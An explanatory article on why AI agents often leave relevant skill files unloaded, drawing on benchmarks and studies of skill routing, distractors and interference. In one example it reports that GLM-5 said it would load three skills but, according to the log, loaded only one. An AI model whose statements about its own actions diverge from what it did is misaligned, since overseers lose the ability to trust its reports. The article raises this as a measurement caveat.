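# The activation gap: why AI agents leave relevant skills unused

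## What is an agent skill, and how does an agent come to load one?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads a request, runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and continues until it has something to hand over. A program called the harness carries out these actions and builds the context, which is all the text the model has at a given step. An agent skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task. Loading a skill brings its full text into the context. Until then, the model has only the skill's name and a short description to go by. Agents often don't load a skill, even when its author wrote it to prevent the mistake they then make.

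A skill can give a model information newer than its training data. Google wrote one for programmers who use its Gemini models, which otherwise tend to write code for software libraries that Google has since replaced. The skill, described in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026), lists the current models and libraries, gives sample code and points to the documentation. Schmid and McDonald tested it on 117 coding prompts and counted any use of an old library as a failure. Without the skill, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash passed 6.8% of the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed at least 95% in every category of prompt. Older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less.

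### What the folder contains

The only file a skill must contain is SKILL.md. It opens with a header that holds the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and description (at most 1,024). Below the header are the instructions, which can take any form, though Agent Skills' *Specification* recommends fewer than 500 lines. Longer material can go into separate files in the same folder, along with scripts for the agent to run and templates for it to copy. In a sample of 767,430 public skills downloaded for *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 59.9% contained only SKILL.md.

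The description is short but important, because it is the model's main evidence about what the skill contains. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Its good example lists the operations (extracting text and tables, filling forms, merging files) and when an agent should use the skill, including words that might appear in a user's message.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard on 18 December. Within a day, Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog on language models, listed Cursor, GitHub, VS Code, goose and several other products as adopters. On 20 December he added OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By late 2026, every major harness shipped with skills, according to *SkillBuffBench*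 (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and 2,014,000 in a later snapshot, but they removed duplicates only within each source, so the second figure probably counts some skills more than once.

### One load, step by step

*Agent Skills*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, goes step by step through a small example that uses a skill for handling PDF files. The steps are much the same in other harnesses.

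1. At the start of the session the harness scans its skill folders and copies every name and description into the context, usually into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation). For this skill the model sees a couple of lines: it extracts text and tables, fills forms and merges documents, and it suits requests that mention PDFs.
2. The user asks the agent to extract the text from a PDF and summarise it.
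3. The model sets the request against the descriptions. If it judges that one fits, it issues a load action. In this example the action is an ordinary command that prints the file SKILL.md. Other harnesses provide a dedicated tool that takes a skill's name; in Google's Gemini CLI the tool is activate_skill.
4. The harness returns the full text of the file as the result of that action, and the text stays in the context from then on.
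5. The model does the work with the instructions in view. They mention a second file about filling in forms, which it leaves closed because this task involves no form.

Nothing forces step 3 to happen. According to the developer guide from Agent Skills, the site that hosts the open standard, most harnesses rely on the model's judgement and do no keyword matching of their own. The model can always start on the PDF without loading a skill. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) stress in *Lost in Implicit Routing* that the agent decides about skills while it is also planning, inspecting files and solving the task, rather than in a separate stage. They call this implicit routing.

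### Why designers load on demand

This design is called progressive disclosure. The agent sees descriptions first, loads a skill's full text on demand, and opens further files only if that text calls for them. The design is meant to save tokens, the units in which models read text and providers bill for it (one token is roughly four characters of English). A name and description together take about 50 to 100 tokens. Anthropic and the specification both put the instructions at under 5,000 tokens, and the median SKILL.md in Li and colleagues' sample is about 1,200.

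If an agent has 20 skills with descriptions of 100 tokens each, the descriptions take up 2,000 tokens. The full texts would take up 24,000 at the median length and 100,000 at the recommended ceiling. A task that needs one skill of median length therefore uses 3,200 tokens under progressive disclosure, against 24,000 if the harness loaded everything at the start. Another reason to load skills selectively comes from *Building an internal agent*, an account of adding skills to the in-house agents of the company Imprint. It reports that irrelevant instructions could confuse those agents, particularly where two sets conflicted, as the formatting rules for ordinary Markdown and for Slack messages do.

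The saving has limits, because each description uses few tokens but a long list of them uses many. Liu and colleagues ran three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) first with only the skills relevant to each task, then with 1,000 irrelevant skills (distractors) installed as well. Average input per run rose from 485,000 tokens to 1.95 million. A separate selector used only about 36,000 tokens to read the long list once, so the increase is what we would expect if the models received the list again at every step, some forty times per run.

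Some harnesses therefore limit the length of the list. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex caps it at roughly 2% of the model's context window (the most text the model can take in at once), or at 8,000 characters if the window size is unknown. Seven maximum-length descriptions would nearly fill those 8,000 characters. If the list is too long, Codex first shortens the descriptions. OpenAI says that with very large collections, Codex may also leave some skills off the list and show a warning. A skill can therefore be installed correctly without anything in the model's context indicating that it exists.

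### Other ways for the text to reach the model

The model usually decides whether to load a skill's text into its context, but the user can also load it with a command. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typing a slash and the skill's name loads the skill at once. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a setting, disable-model-invocation, that lets only the user load a skill. An author might want that for a skill that publishes software to live servers.

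A hook is code in the harness that runs at a fixed event, such as when a user's message arrives or just before the agent edits a file, regardless of what the model decides. It can add a skill's text to the context. Similarly, a workflow's configuration in the Imprint system can mark certain skills as required. Imprint's author suspects that this is "a bit of an anti-pattern" and that the agent should choose, but built it anyway because it was easy.

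The oldest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in an instruction file instead of a skill. The harness loads this file, CLAUDE.md in Claude Code or AGENTS.md in Codex, into the context at the start of every session. The rule is therefore present whether or not the task calls for it, and it takes up tokens on every turn. Schmid and McDonald mention tests by the company Vercel in which an instruction file worked better than a skill.

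Each of these alternatives depends on a person. A command helps only if the user remembers that the skill exists, a hook only if its programmer anticipated the right event, and an always-loaded file only if someone keeps it short. With progressive disclosure, the model has to recognize that it needs a skill from a line or two of description.

### The activation gap as a chain of probabilities

The activation gap is agents' failure to load an available skill when a task needs it. A working group of the Agentic AI Foundation noticed the problem early, while looking at ways to deliver skills over a network protocol. It found that models often ignored the skills and went straight to their tools, sometimes failing before they came across the skill they needed.

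Researchers measure the gap in different ways, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Liu and colleagues use the term "skill routing collapse" to describe how the gap widens as skill libraries grow. Their main measure is loaded-skill recall, the share of relevant skills that the agent loads. It equals |G ∩ L| / |G|, where G is the set of skills relevant to the task and L is the set the agent loads. They also report the zero-load rate, the share of runs in which the agent loads no skill. Li and colleagues report a "Skill Invocation Rate", the share of runs in which the agent loads at least one of the task's own skills. A run in which the agent loads one of four relevant skills counts as a full success on this measure but scores 25% on recall. Dong and colleagues propose measuring the loss in task scores instead, as the score an agent reaches with skills a person picked for the task minus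 the score it reaches when it must search a whole library.

What the gap costs depends on the steps around it. Dong and colleagues list them for an agent in ordinary use: it sees the descriptions, must recognise that one applies, must choose it over plausible alternatives, and must then follow it. With recognition and choice folded into loading, and a last term for whether the advice works, the share of failures that a skill repairs is a product:

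P(repair) = P(visible) × P(loaded | visible) × P(followed | loaded) × P(failure repaired | followed)

Each factor covers only tasks that the model would fail without the skill. As an invented example, suppose the description is always in the context, the agent loads the skill half the time, follows it in 80% of the runs where it loads it, and succeeds in 80% of the runs where it follows it. The skill then fixes 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the failures, or about a third, even though there is little wrong with the skill itself. If its author rewrote the text until the agent always followed it and it always worked, that share would rise only to 0.5. Loading the existing text every time would raise it to 0.64.

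The restriction to tasks the model would otherwise fail matters because an agent might load the skill on half of all tasks but on only a fifth of those it would fail without it. This could happen if the agent loads the skill most readily when the work is already familiar. With the other factors unchanged, the product would drop to 0.128, even though the overall loading rate would still be one half.

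### SkillsBench and the gain from supplied skills

Much of the evidence on skills comes from SkillsBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, or from experiments that reuse its tasks. The latest version has 87 tasks in eight domains, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and software engineering. Li and colleagues selected them from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. People wrote the task instructions. The skills came from public repositories or the contributors' professional experience, and each had to apply to a class of problems and could not contain the answer to its task. A fixed test script marks each result as pass or fail, without a language model as judge.

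Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running every task three times without skills and three times with the task's own skills installed, for 9,396 runs in all. With skills, the average pass rate rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, but the gains varied widely. In the open-source harness OpenHands, GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only 4.1. The harness also made a difference, with Claude Opus 4.7 reaching 61.2% with skills in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

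Skills raised pass rates most on tasks that require a specific procedure, such as finding stations at risk of flooding from river-flow data. Without skills, the agents improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. The skill gave the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls to fit it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. In the three combinations where Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills, the pass rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills.

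They also express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement. Averaged over the 18 combinations, skills closed 25.5% of the distance between the pass rate without skills and 100%. This figure is the closest measurement of the product in the chain above, but it also subtracts the harm skills do, and the pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. It also includes whatever the agents lost by not loading skills. The skills were installed, but the instructions never named them, and the share of runs in which an agent loaded at least one ranged from 46.4% to 99.2% across combinations.

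The tasks have changed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on improving skills automatically, lists earlier studies that used sets of 85 and 86 tasks. It warns that scores are not directly comparable across versions, partly because some shared tasks have new instructions or skills.

The 16.6 points probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. The skills Li and colleagues chose were from the top quarter by quality and average 10.1 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Each agent also had only the skills for its own task to choose from, whereas most skills in an installed library are irrelevant to the task at hand. Dong and colleagues have designed a benchmark that compares these two situations on models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they have not yet published results.

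## How often do relevant skills stay unloaded?

On SkillsBench, some agents loaded none of their task's skills in more than half of their runs, while the best loaded at least one in almost every run. Rates in other experiments vary across much of the same range, partly because the models and harnesses differ and partly because the researchers counted different things.

### What counts as a load

A run's log shows whether the agent loaded a skill, because it lists each action the agent took and what the harness returned. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) counts a skill as loaded once a tool call returns text from the skill's SKILL.md to the agent or to a subagent (a helper that the agent starts for part of the job). In Claude Code and the open-source harness OpenCode, this is normally a call to a dedicated skill tool. In Codex and Pi, another open-source harness, it is a file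 read or a command that prints the file. *Skill Roulette* counts both kinds of load in every harness, because an agent that has a skill tool can also open the file directly. A partial read counts, a call that returns an error does not, and repeated loads of the same skill count as one.

An agent's statement that it will consult a skill, or has consulted one, doesn't prove that it did. In an example from Liu, Chen and Zhang, GLM-5 had to build a cruise controller for a car. They prompted the model to consider its skills before starting. It wrote that it would load three and gave the purpose of each, but the log shows that it loaded only the first. The run failed. Passing a task doesn't prove that a model loaded a skill either, since it may have known the procedure already.

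It's impossible to tell from the log whether the agent should have loaded the skill. Benchmarks assume that the skills written for a task are the relevant ones, but *Skill or Skip?* (2026) argues that even a relevant skill can be unnecessary at a given point in the work. It also reports that harmful loads often look much like helpful ones in the same context. Some of the unloaded skills in the figures below therefore would not have helped the agent.

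### From logs to rates

Suppose a task has two relevant skills, *pdf* and *charts*, and the library also contains an irrelevant one, *slides*. The table shows four invented runs. A false load means loading an irrelevant skill, and precision is the share of loaded skills that are relevant.

| Run | Skills loaded | Recall | Zero-load run? | False loads | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *pdf*, *charts* | 100% | no | 0 | 100% |
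| 2 | *pdf* | 50% | no | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | *pdf*, *slides* | 50% | no | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | none | 0% | yes | 0 | undefined |
| All four | | 50% on average | 25% of runs | in 25% of runs | 83% on average |

A researcher could truthfully report that the agent loaded a relevant skill in 75% of these runs, that its recall was 50%, or that it loaded every skill it needed in 25% of the runs. Precision makes the agent look best, but it leaves out run 4. An agent that almost never loaded a skill could still have a precision of 100%.

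The more skills a task needs, the more often an agent loads some of them but not all. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent needs four skills and loads each independently with a probability of 0.6, it will load all four only 13% of the time. Liu, Chen and Zhang measured a similar decline with no distractors installed. Recall was 91.9% on tasks with one relevant skill, 68.7% on tasks with two or three, and 58.8% on tasks with four or more. Across all tasks, recall was 73.6% and the zero-load rate was 9.3%. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 each loaded about 79% of the relevant skills, and MiniMax M2.5 loaded 62.3%.

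False loads are much rarer than missed ones. Even with 1,000 distractors available, they occurred in only 7.2% of the three models' runs. In about half of those runs, the agent loaded a skill whose description closely resembled that of a relevant skill it had missed, such as *pdf-reader* in place of *pdf*. Some of these substitutes may have worked just as well, so counting them all as false loads is strict.

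### A study of 34,000 public skills

SkillsBench gives the agent a few skills written for its task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed that help in stages. (This is not the Liu of *Lost in Implicit Routing*.) They collected 34,198 skills from two public listing sites, keeping those with permissive licences and removing duplicates and skills without a name or description. They ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times under each of six conditions, for 252 runs per model and condition.

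Each of the three models ran in one harness: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 in Terminus-2, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in Qwen-Code. The next table shows Claude's results in the six conditions. The last column shows how each condition differs from the one above it.

| Condition | Skills the agent has | Pass rate | Change in points | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced loading | The task's own, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | | |
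| Agent's choice | The same skills, without the instruction | 51.2% | −4.2 | Loading |
| Distractors added | The same skills among others, five in all | 43.5% | −7.7 | Loading, plus any harm from the added skills |
| Own search | Five that the agent finds in the full collection, which includes the task's own | 40.1% | −3.4 | Search, then loading |
| Own search, task's own removed | Five that the agent finds among the public skills | 38.4% | −1.7 | Poor fit |
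| No skills | None | 35.4% | −3.0 | The benefit that was left |

When Claude could choose whether to load skills, it loaded at least one in 62.2% of runs and none in the other 37.8%. It loaded all of the task's skills in 49% of runs, and in 31% when distractors were added. In a test by Vercel, an agent never loaded the available skill in 56% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions*.

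The other two models loaded skills more often and passed fewer tasks. Each cell below gives the share of runs in which the agent loaded any skill, followed by the pass rate.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | 62.2% / 51.2% | 86.1% / 38.9% | 73.8% / 31.6% |
| Own search | 44.4% / 40.1% | 69.7% / 33.5% | 65.5% / 26.7% |
| Own search, task's own removed | 16.3% / 38.4% | 37.7% / 19.8% | 54.8% / 19.7% |
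| No skills | 0% / 35.4% | 0% / 21.8% | 0% / 20.5% |

Liu, Ji and colleagues attribute Kimi's high loading rate to its harness. That is plausible, but they ran each model in only one harness, so their data cannot separate the harness's effect from the model's. Results for the same model also differ between studies. On a subset of 37 SkillsBench tasks without distractors, Liu, Chen and Zhang measured a recall of 81.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Recall can't exceed the share of runs in which the agent loads at least one relevant skill, so Claude must have loaded a skill in at least 81.3% of those runs, compared with 62.2% in Liu, Ji and colleagues' study. The choice of tasks or the harness may explain the difference.

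### Which losses come from loading

Only the comparison between forced loading and the agent's own choice isolates the effect of loading, because the tasks and skills stay the same. When the agent could choose, Claude's pass rate fell 4.2 points, or about 11 of its 252 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of about 4.4 points for that difference. Comparing the same tasks in both conditions makes the estimate somewhat more precise, but chance could still explain the drop. Qwen's pass rate fell 9.6 points, or about 24 runs. Kimi passed one more run when it could choose (38.9% against 38.5%), which is consistent with how often it loaded skills without being forced.

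Claude's loss was surprisingly small, given that it loaded the full set of skills in only half of its runs. This may be partly because a partial set was often enough, or because Claude skipped skills it didn't need.

The distractors did more damage, although the agent still had only five skills to choose from. That number is ordinary, since Lee and colleagues use four because it is the median among 313 public code repositories with 1,000 to 9,000 stars and more than one skill. But Liu, Ji and colleagues found their distractors by searching the collection for each task, so these skills probably looked more plausible than randomly selected ones would. An agent could also load a distractor and follow its advice, so the 7.7-point loss may include harm from bad instructions as well as missed loads. Not every model did worse at this step, as Qwen's pass rate rose by 2.1 points.

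Forced loading gained Claude 20 points over having no skills. The two steps together removed 11.9 of those points, more than half the gain, before the agent had to search for anything.

Relevant skills can also stay unloaded because the agent's search misses them. In the chain of probabilities from the previous section, P(visible) is 1 when someone puts the right skills in front of the agent, and it drops when the agent has to find them. Each agent was given instructions for searching the collection by keyword, by meaning or by both, and was told to split the task into parts and search for each. With the best method, 65.5% of the skills written for a task appeared among Claude's top five results. A single search by meaning with the task description found 47.0%, and keyword searches found 26.6%. These figures don't measure loading, but they limit it, since even an agent that loaded all five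 results from the best method would miss about a third of the right skills.

After the researchers removed the skills written for the tasks, a low loading rate was no longer a clear sign of failure. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated how well the skills Claude found covered the task, and the average rating fell from 4.01 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Claude loaded one of these skills in 16.3% of runs and scored 3.0 percentage points higher than it did with no skills. Kimi and Qwen loaded them more often and scored 2.0 and 0.8 percentage points lower than they did with no skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but the differences amount to about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen.

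### More loading without better results

In the same study, the researchers tested what happens when loading rates rise. Each agent attempted a task with the skills it had found, judged its own work without access to the tests, and wrote a new set of skills based on the experience. It then did the task again with the new set.

With the new descriptions, Claude's loading rate rose from 44.4% to 72.2% and its pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the original search could find the skills written for the task. Without those skills in the collection, its loading rate rose even more, from 16.3% to 61.1%, but its pass rate fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.9%. The new descriptions had led Claude to load skills that didn't help it. When the search could find the skills written for the task, Kimi's loading rate rose from 69.7% to 95.2%, but its pass rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7%.

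A method that used less compute rewrote each skill without reference to the task. When the collection included the task's own skills, this method lowered Claude's loading rate to 32.9% but raised its pass rate slightly, to 42.0%.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 general computing tasks that come without skills of their own, Claude passed 57.7% with no skills, 61.4% with the public skills it found, and 65.5% after rewriting those skills for the task. Rewriting also raised its loading rate from 40.8% to 74.9%. Liu, Ji and colleagues attribute the pattern to the quality of the original skills, which their judge rated at about 4 wherever rewriting helped Claude. An agent can combine and refine useful advice from several skills, but rewriting helps little if none of them contains any.

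### The expert profiles in MIMEO

Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, measured the loading of skills that profile a named expert's thinking. The MIMEO tool compiles these profiles from public essays, talks and interviews. Kassis made profiles of four AI researchers and engineers (Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean) and tested whether the profiles improved an agent's engineering work. In the main experiment, the profile was an always-loaded file. In a smaller one, Kassis installed the same four profiles as skills and let Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, decide whether to load them.

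The smaller experiment paired each profile with four tasks, for 16 runs. According to the log, the agent loaded the profile in five of those runs, or 31%. It loaded Karpathy's profile three times, and Dean's and He's once each.

The 95% interval around that 31% runs from 14% to 56%. Even an agent that loaded profiles half the time would load them in five or fewer of 16 runs about one time in ten. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the 16 runs reuse the same four tasks and the agent may be more likely to load a profile on some tasks than on others. Karpathy's profile was loaded in three of four runs and Sutton's in none of four, but that is too few runs to show that either description works better.

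It is also unclear whether the agent should have loaded more. Kassis points out that even an accurate account of what Sutton wants to research may seem irrelevant when the task is to review code. No earlier result had shown that the profiles helped with these tasks, so the 31% does not measure recall, as the figures above do.

The quality of the work hardly depended on how the profile reached the agent. Kassis planted 21 problems across the four tasks and scored the share the agent found, with half credit for a partial finding. Coverage was 97.9% with the profiles available on demand and 95.7% with them always loaded. These scores do not show that loading on demand works as well, because the agent found 95% to 97% of the problems with no profile at all. That left room to improve by only about one problem in 21, and blank profiles would probably have given much the same scores. In 11 of the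 16 on-demand runs, the agent never saw the profile's full text.

To show that an agent loads skills when it should, an experiment needs tasks on which the skill changes the result. Kassis had a suitable set of 20 questions about statements that each appeared in only one source. The agent answered all 20 with the profile always loaded, and at most 10 without access to the sources, so it would have missed many of them if it hadn't loaded the profile. But the experiment with on-demand loading used only the engineering tasks.

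### Newer models and everyday use

Lee and colleagues have designed a larger experiment on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. They preregistered 20,400 trials and have not yet reported results. Every trial uses the same codebase, a small web server. The researchers will vary the wording of the skill's name, its description and the request, as well as the number of installed skills (up to 140). They will also repeat each trial with identical inputs to see how much loading varies by chance.

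The starting rate in this experiment will be high by design. Before the main trials, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code must load the right skill in 60 out of 60 attempts for each of four tasks. If it misses once, Lee and colleagues will look for a fault in the task or the skill, revise it and test again. Sixty successes in a row indicate a true rate above 95%, but only for tasks and skills selected to produce it. The useful results will be the declines from that level. Most conditions have just ten trials, so a difference between two of them must be at least 40 percentage points to count as significant.

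Logs from everyday use would avoid the artificial setting of a benchmark, but they lack its list of relevant skills. A company can count how often its agents load no skills, but to calculate recall, someone has to review the requests and decide which skills each one needed. For example, a zero-load rate of 80% would be no problem if none of those requests needed a skill.

Public skills also have worse descriptions. Gao and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description that an agent could use to choose them. Gao and colleagues also set out to shorten 600 skills, 64 of which had original descriptions that failed to make an agent load them. The loading rates measured on SkillsBench are probably too optimistic for skills like these.

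## Why does an agent that can pick out the right skill fail to load it?

As a library fills up with irrelevant skills, agents load fewer of the relevant ones, even though the same models can still find most of those skills when that is their only task. Liu and colleagues measured both abilities in *Lost in Implicit Routing* and found that the length of the skill list doesn't explain the failure by itself. They propose two other explanations, which they inferred from the agents' behavior without examining the models' internal workings.

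### Adding irrelevant skills

For each of 82 SkillsBench tasks, Liu and colleagues kept the instructions, files, tests and relevant skills fixed and changed only the number of distractors, which they sampled from more than 20,000 skills on a public marketplace. GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 ran every task three times at each library size. In a separate test, the same models saw the task and the full list of skill descriptions but only had to name up to five skills that were likely to help.

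| Distractors | Recall while doing the task | Zero-load rate | Recall when only choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 73.9% |

The working agents missed these skills even though their prompt required them to check for a matching skill before running any commands and directed them to use skills instead of writing their own solutions.

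Agents left about a quarter of the relevant skills unloaded even when every skill on the list was relevant, so irrelevant descriptions can't be the reason. The load action may be part of the reason. It accepted only one skill name, so an agent that wanted four skills needed four turns to load them unless it printed the files with ordinary commands. Agents may also have been right to skip some of the skills. The 98.4% score in the choosing test is less impressive than it looks, since a model could score almost as well by naming everything on the list.

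With 1,000 distractors, the models named about 74 out of every 100 relevant skills when they only had to choose, but loaded about 27 while working. If the working agents loaded few skills that they would have missed in the choosing test, then about 26 of the 73 unloaded skills were ones the models failed to pick out, and about 47 were ones they could pick out but didn't load. The gap between naming and loading was largest for GLM-5, which named 82.5% of the relevant skills and loaded 20.9%. Kimi K2.5 named 80.7% and loaded 40.5%, and MiniMax M2.5 named 58.4% and loaded 21.5%.

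The smaller group shows that large libraries also make skills harder to recognize. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a similar decline from a separate experiment, in which selection accuracy fell from 96% to 98% with 16 or 32 skills to 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. It cautions that the library size at which accuracy drops depends on how long the descriptions are and how much the skills overlap.

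Loading a skill also takes more work than naming one. A model that only has to list skills can include any that might help with no downside, whereas a working agent has to use a turn to load each one and then read over a thousand tokens. The agents may therefore have loaded a skill only when the match was obvious. With 1,000 distractors, 76% to 89% of the skills they loaded were relevant, depending on the model, which fits that explanation. The gap between 74 and 27 probably includes some skills that the agent noticed and decided it could do without.

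### Masking the distractors

To find out what about the long list caused the problem, Liu and colleagues tested variations of ten of the tasks with 1,000 distractors. In one, they replaced each distractor's name, description and file location with placeholder text of about the same length, leaving the relevant skills readable. In another, they left the list unchanged and told the agent to consider its skills before starting work. Each of the three models ran each task three times, for up to 90 runs per condition.

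The last column below, calculated from the two before it, gives the average recall in runs where the agent loaded at least one skill.

| Condition | Recall | Zero-load rate | Recall in runs with a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 73.5% | 5.6% | 78% |
| 1,000 distractors | 18.6% | 62.2% | 49% |
| 1,000 masked distractors | 63.9% | 23.6% | 84% |
| 1,000 distractors, plan first | 44.6% | 15.7% | 53% |

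Masking restored most of the lost recall even though the context was still about as long, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues conclude that the distractors do harm because the meaning of their descriptions makes each one look like another action the agent might take. They call this semantic interference.

They also masked one part of the entry at a time, with a single run per task and model. Hiding only the descriptions raised recall from 18.3% to 63.3%, about as much as hiding everything. Hiding only the names raised it to 43.7%, and hiding only the locations raised it to 47.5%. Hiding names and locations together left the agent with nothing it could directly use to load a distractor, but recall reached only 51.7%, so the remaining descriptions evidently still interfered. With 30 runs per condition, the ranking of the smaller effects is uncertain, but the advantage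 of hiding descriptions is fairly large.

The masking result could also be explained by easier searching. Among a thousand rows of placeholders, the few readable entries are easy to spot, and all of them are relevant, so masking practically marks the right answers as well as removing the competing meanings. Even hiding only the locations gives the agent a clue, because the relevant skills are then the only ones with a usable file path. A useful control would replace the distractors' descriptions with sentences of the same length that don't describe skills, such as weather reports. If recall stayed low, the problem would be having to read through a lot of meaningful text. If it recovered, descriptions of alternative skills would be the more likely cause. The published experiments don't separate these possibilities.

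### Telling the agent to plan first

The instruction to plan reduced the zero-load rate to 15.7%, a larger reduction than masking achieved. But when agents given this instruction loaded any skills, they loaded only about half of the relevant ones, hardly more than without it. With masked distractors, agents that loaded anything usually loaded nearly all the relevant skills.

Liu and colleagues then compared the skills named in the agent's first response with those named by a model that only had to choose skills. Both saw almost the same text, which included the task and the full list of skills. The main difference was that the agent also had to solve the task. In its first response, the agent named 39.9% of the relevant skills, compared with 70.6% for the choosing model, and it named all of them in 20.5% of runs, compared with 54.4%.

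Liu and colleagues infer a second cause from this difference, which is that choosing skills competes with doing the task. They call this instruction interference. They suggest that during a task, each description works like a small conditional instruction to load the skill if a certain situation arises. An agent with 1,000 distractors has more than a thousand of these to keep track of while it reads files and writes code. When the model only has to choose a skill, the same descriptions are just text to compare with the request. They acknowledge that they are interpreting the model's behaviour and have not measured what happens inside it.

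Some of this difference could also arise because naming a skill has a smaller downside for the choosing model than for the agent. An agent that is about to start work might name only the skills it needs for the first few steps. That would fit the finding that agents loaded 44.6% of the relevant skills, more than the 39.9% they had planned, because they sometimes loaded skills they hadn't mentioned at the start.

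Planning went wrong in different ways in two failed runs. In the cruise-controller run described earlier, GLM-5 loaded only one of the three skills it had planned to load. It must have recognized the other two, since it had just explained what each was for. In the other run, MiniMax M2.5 had to build a bubble chart with D3, a JavaScript library for graphics. Its step-by-step plan included downloading D3 and adding interactive features but mentioned no skills, and it never loaded the *d3-visualization* skill. It is unclear from the log whether MiniMax overlooked that skill or judged it unnecessary.

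### Competition with a task in other experiments

Experiments that don't involve skills also show that models miss things when they have other work to do. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model brings up an earlier fact when it becomes important. In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi and later writes that they have arrived. A helpful model would remind them about the cello without being asked. A comparison version of the same conversation adds a direct question about where the cello is.

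GPT-4o answered such questions correctly at least 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. The information was evidently still available to the model, as the relevant skills were to the agents in the choosing test.

Zhang and colleagues also added an unrelated request to the message that should have prompted the reminder. GPT-4.1's success rate halved, from 73.4% to 36.7%. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort fell only from 98.2% to 91.6%, so unrelated requests may be a smaller problem for stronger models. But GPT-5.2 also gave many unnecessary reminders. When the conversation had already resolved the problem, it withheld the reminder in only 43.9% of cases, compared with 82.7% for GPT-4o.

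Most of these scenarios lack an explicit instruction to remember, but an agent's skill prompt contains one. The closest comparison is a variation in which the user asked GPT-4.1 to warn them in case they forgot. Its success rate on tasks about keeping track of objects and settings rose from 57.4% to 100%. When the final message also contained an unrelated request, the rate was only 60.2%, even with the instruction. An instruction to check for skills could similarly lose its effect once the agent has a task to do.

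*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested plain formatting instructions, such as ending with a particular phrase, on o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The models followed the instructions 86% to 89% of the time without extra work, but only 67% to 72% of the time when they also had five arithmetic problems to solve. Compliance fell most for instructions to do something at the end of the response, and hardly fell for prohibitions such as avoiding commas. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition at every word, whereas it has to remember a final phrase until the right moment. Loading a skill is more like writing the final phrase, because the agent has to do it at a particular point.

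Making the instruction more prominent and adding a reminder at the end restored compliance to at least 90% in all of Mittal's conditions, a better result than the plan-first prompt achieved with skills. One reason may be that the model has only one instruction to remember in the formatting test and doesn't have to find it among a thousand others. The reminder prompts also left out the original writing assignment and kept only its formatting rule, so some of the improvement may come from the models having less to do.

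### Successful tasks can hide missing skills

Liu and colleagues also tested three proprietary models on 37 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded 81.3% of the relevant skills with no distractors and 30.9% with 1,000, but its pass rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, a difference of one task.

| Model | Recall, 0 distractors | Recall, 1,000 distractors | Tasks passed, 0 distractors | Tasks passed, 1,000 distractors |
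|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.3% | 30.9% | 24 of 37 | 23 of 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 43.0% | 22 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2% | 49.3% | 20 of 37 | 16 of 37 |

Claude lost the most recall but the fewest tasks, and GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. With so few tasks, the ranking could easily be due to chance. Still, a company that monitored only Claude's completed work would have had no reason to suspect that it was failing to load more than two-thirds of its relevant skills.

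The scoring method also makes the pass rate look stable. The study uses Pass@3, which here counts a task as passed if the agent solves it in at least one of three runs. If an agent's chance of solving a task in a single run falls from 60% to 40%, its chance of passing falls only from 94% to 78%. A user who runs each task once would see the full 20-point drop.

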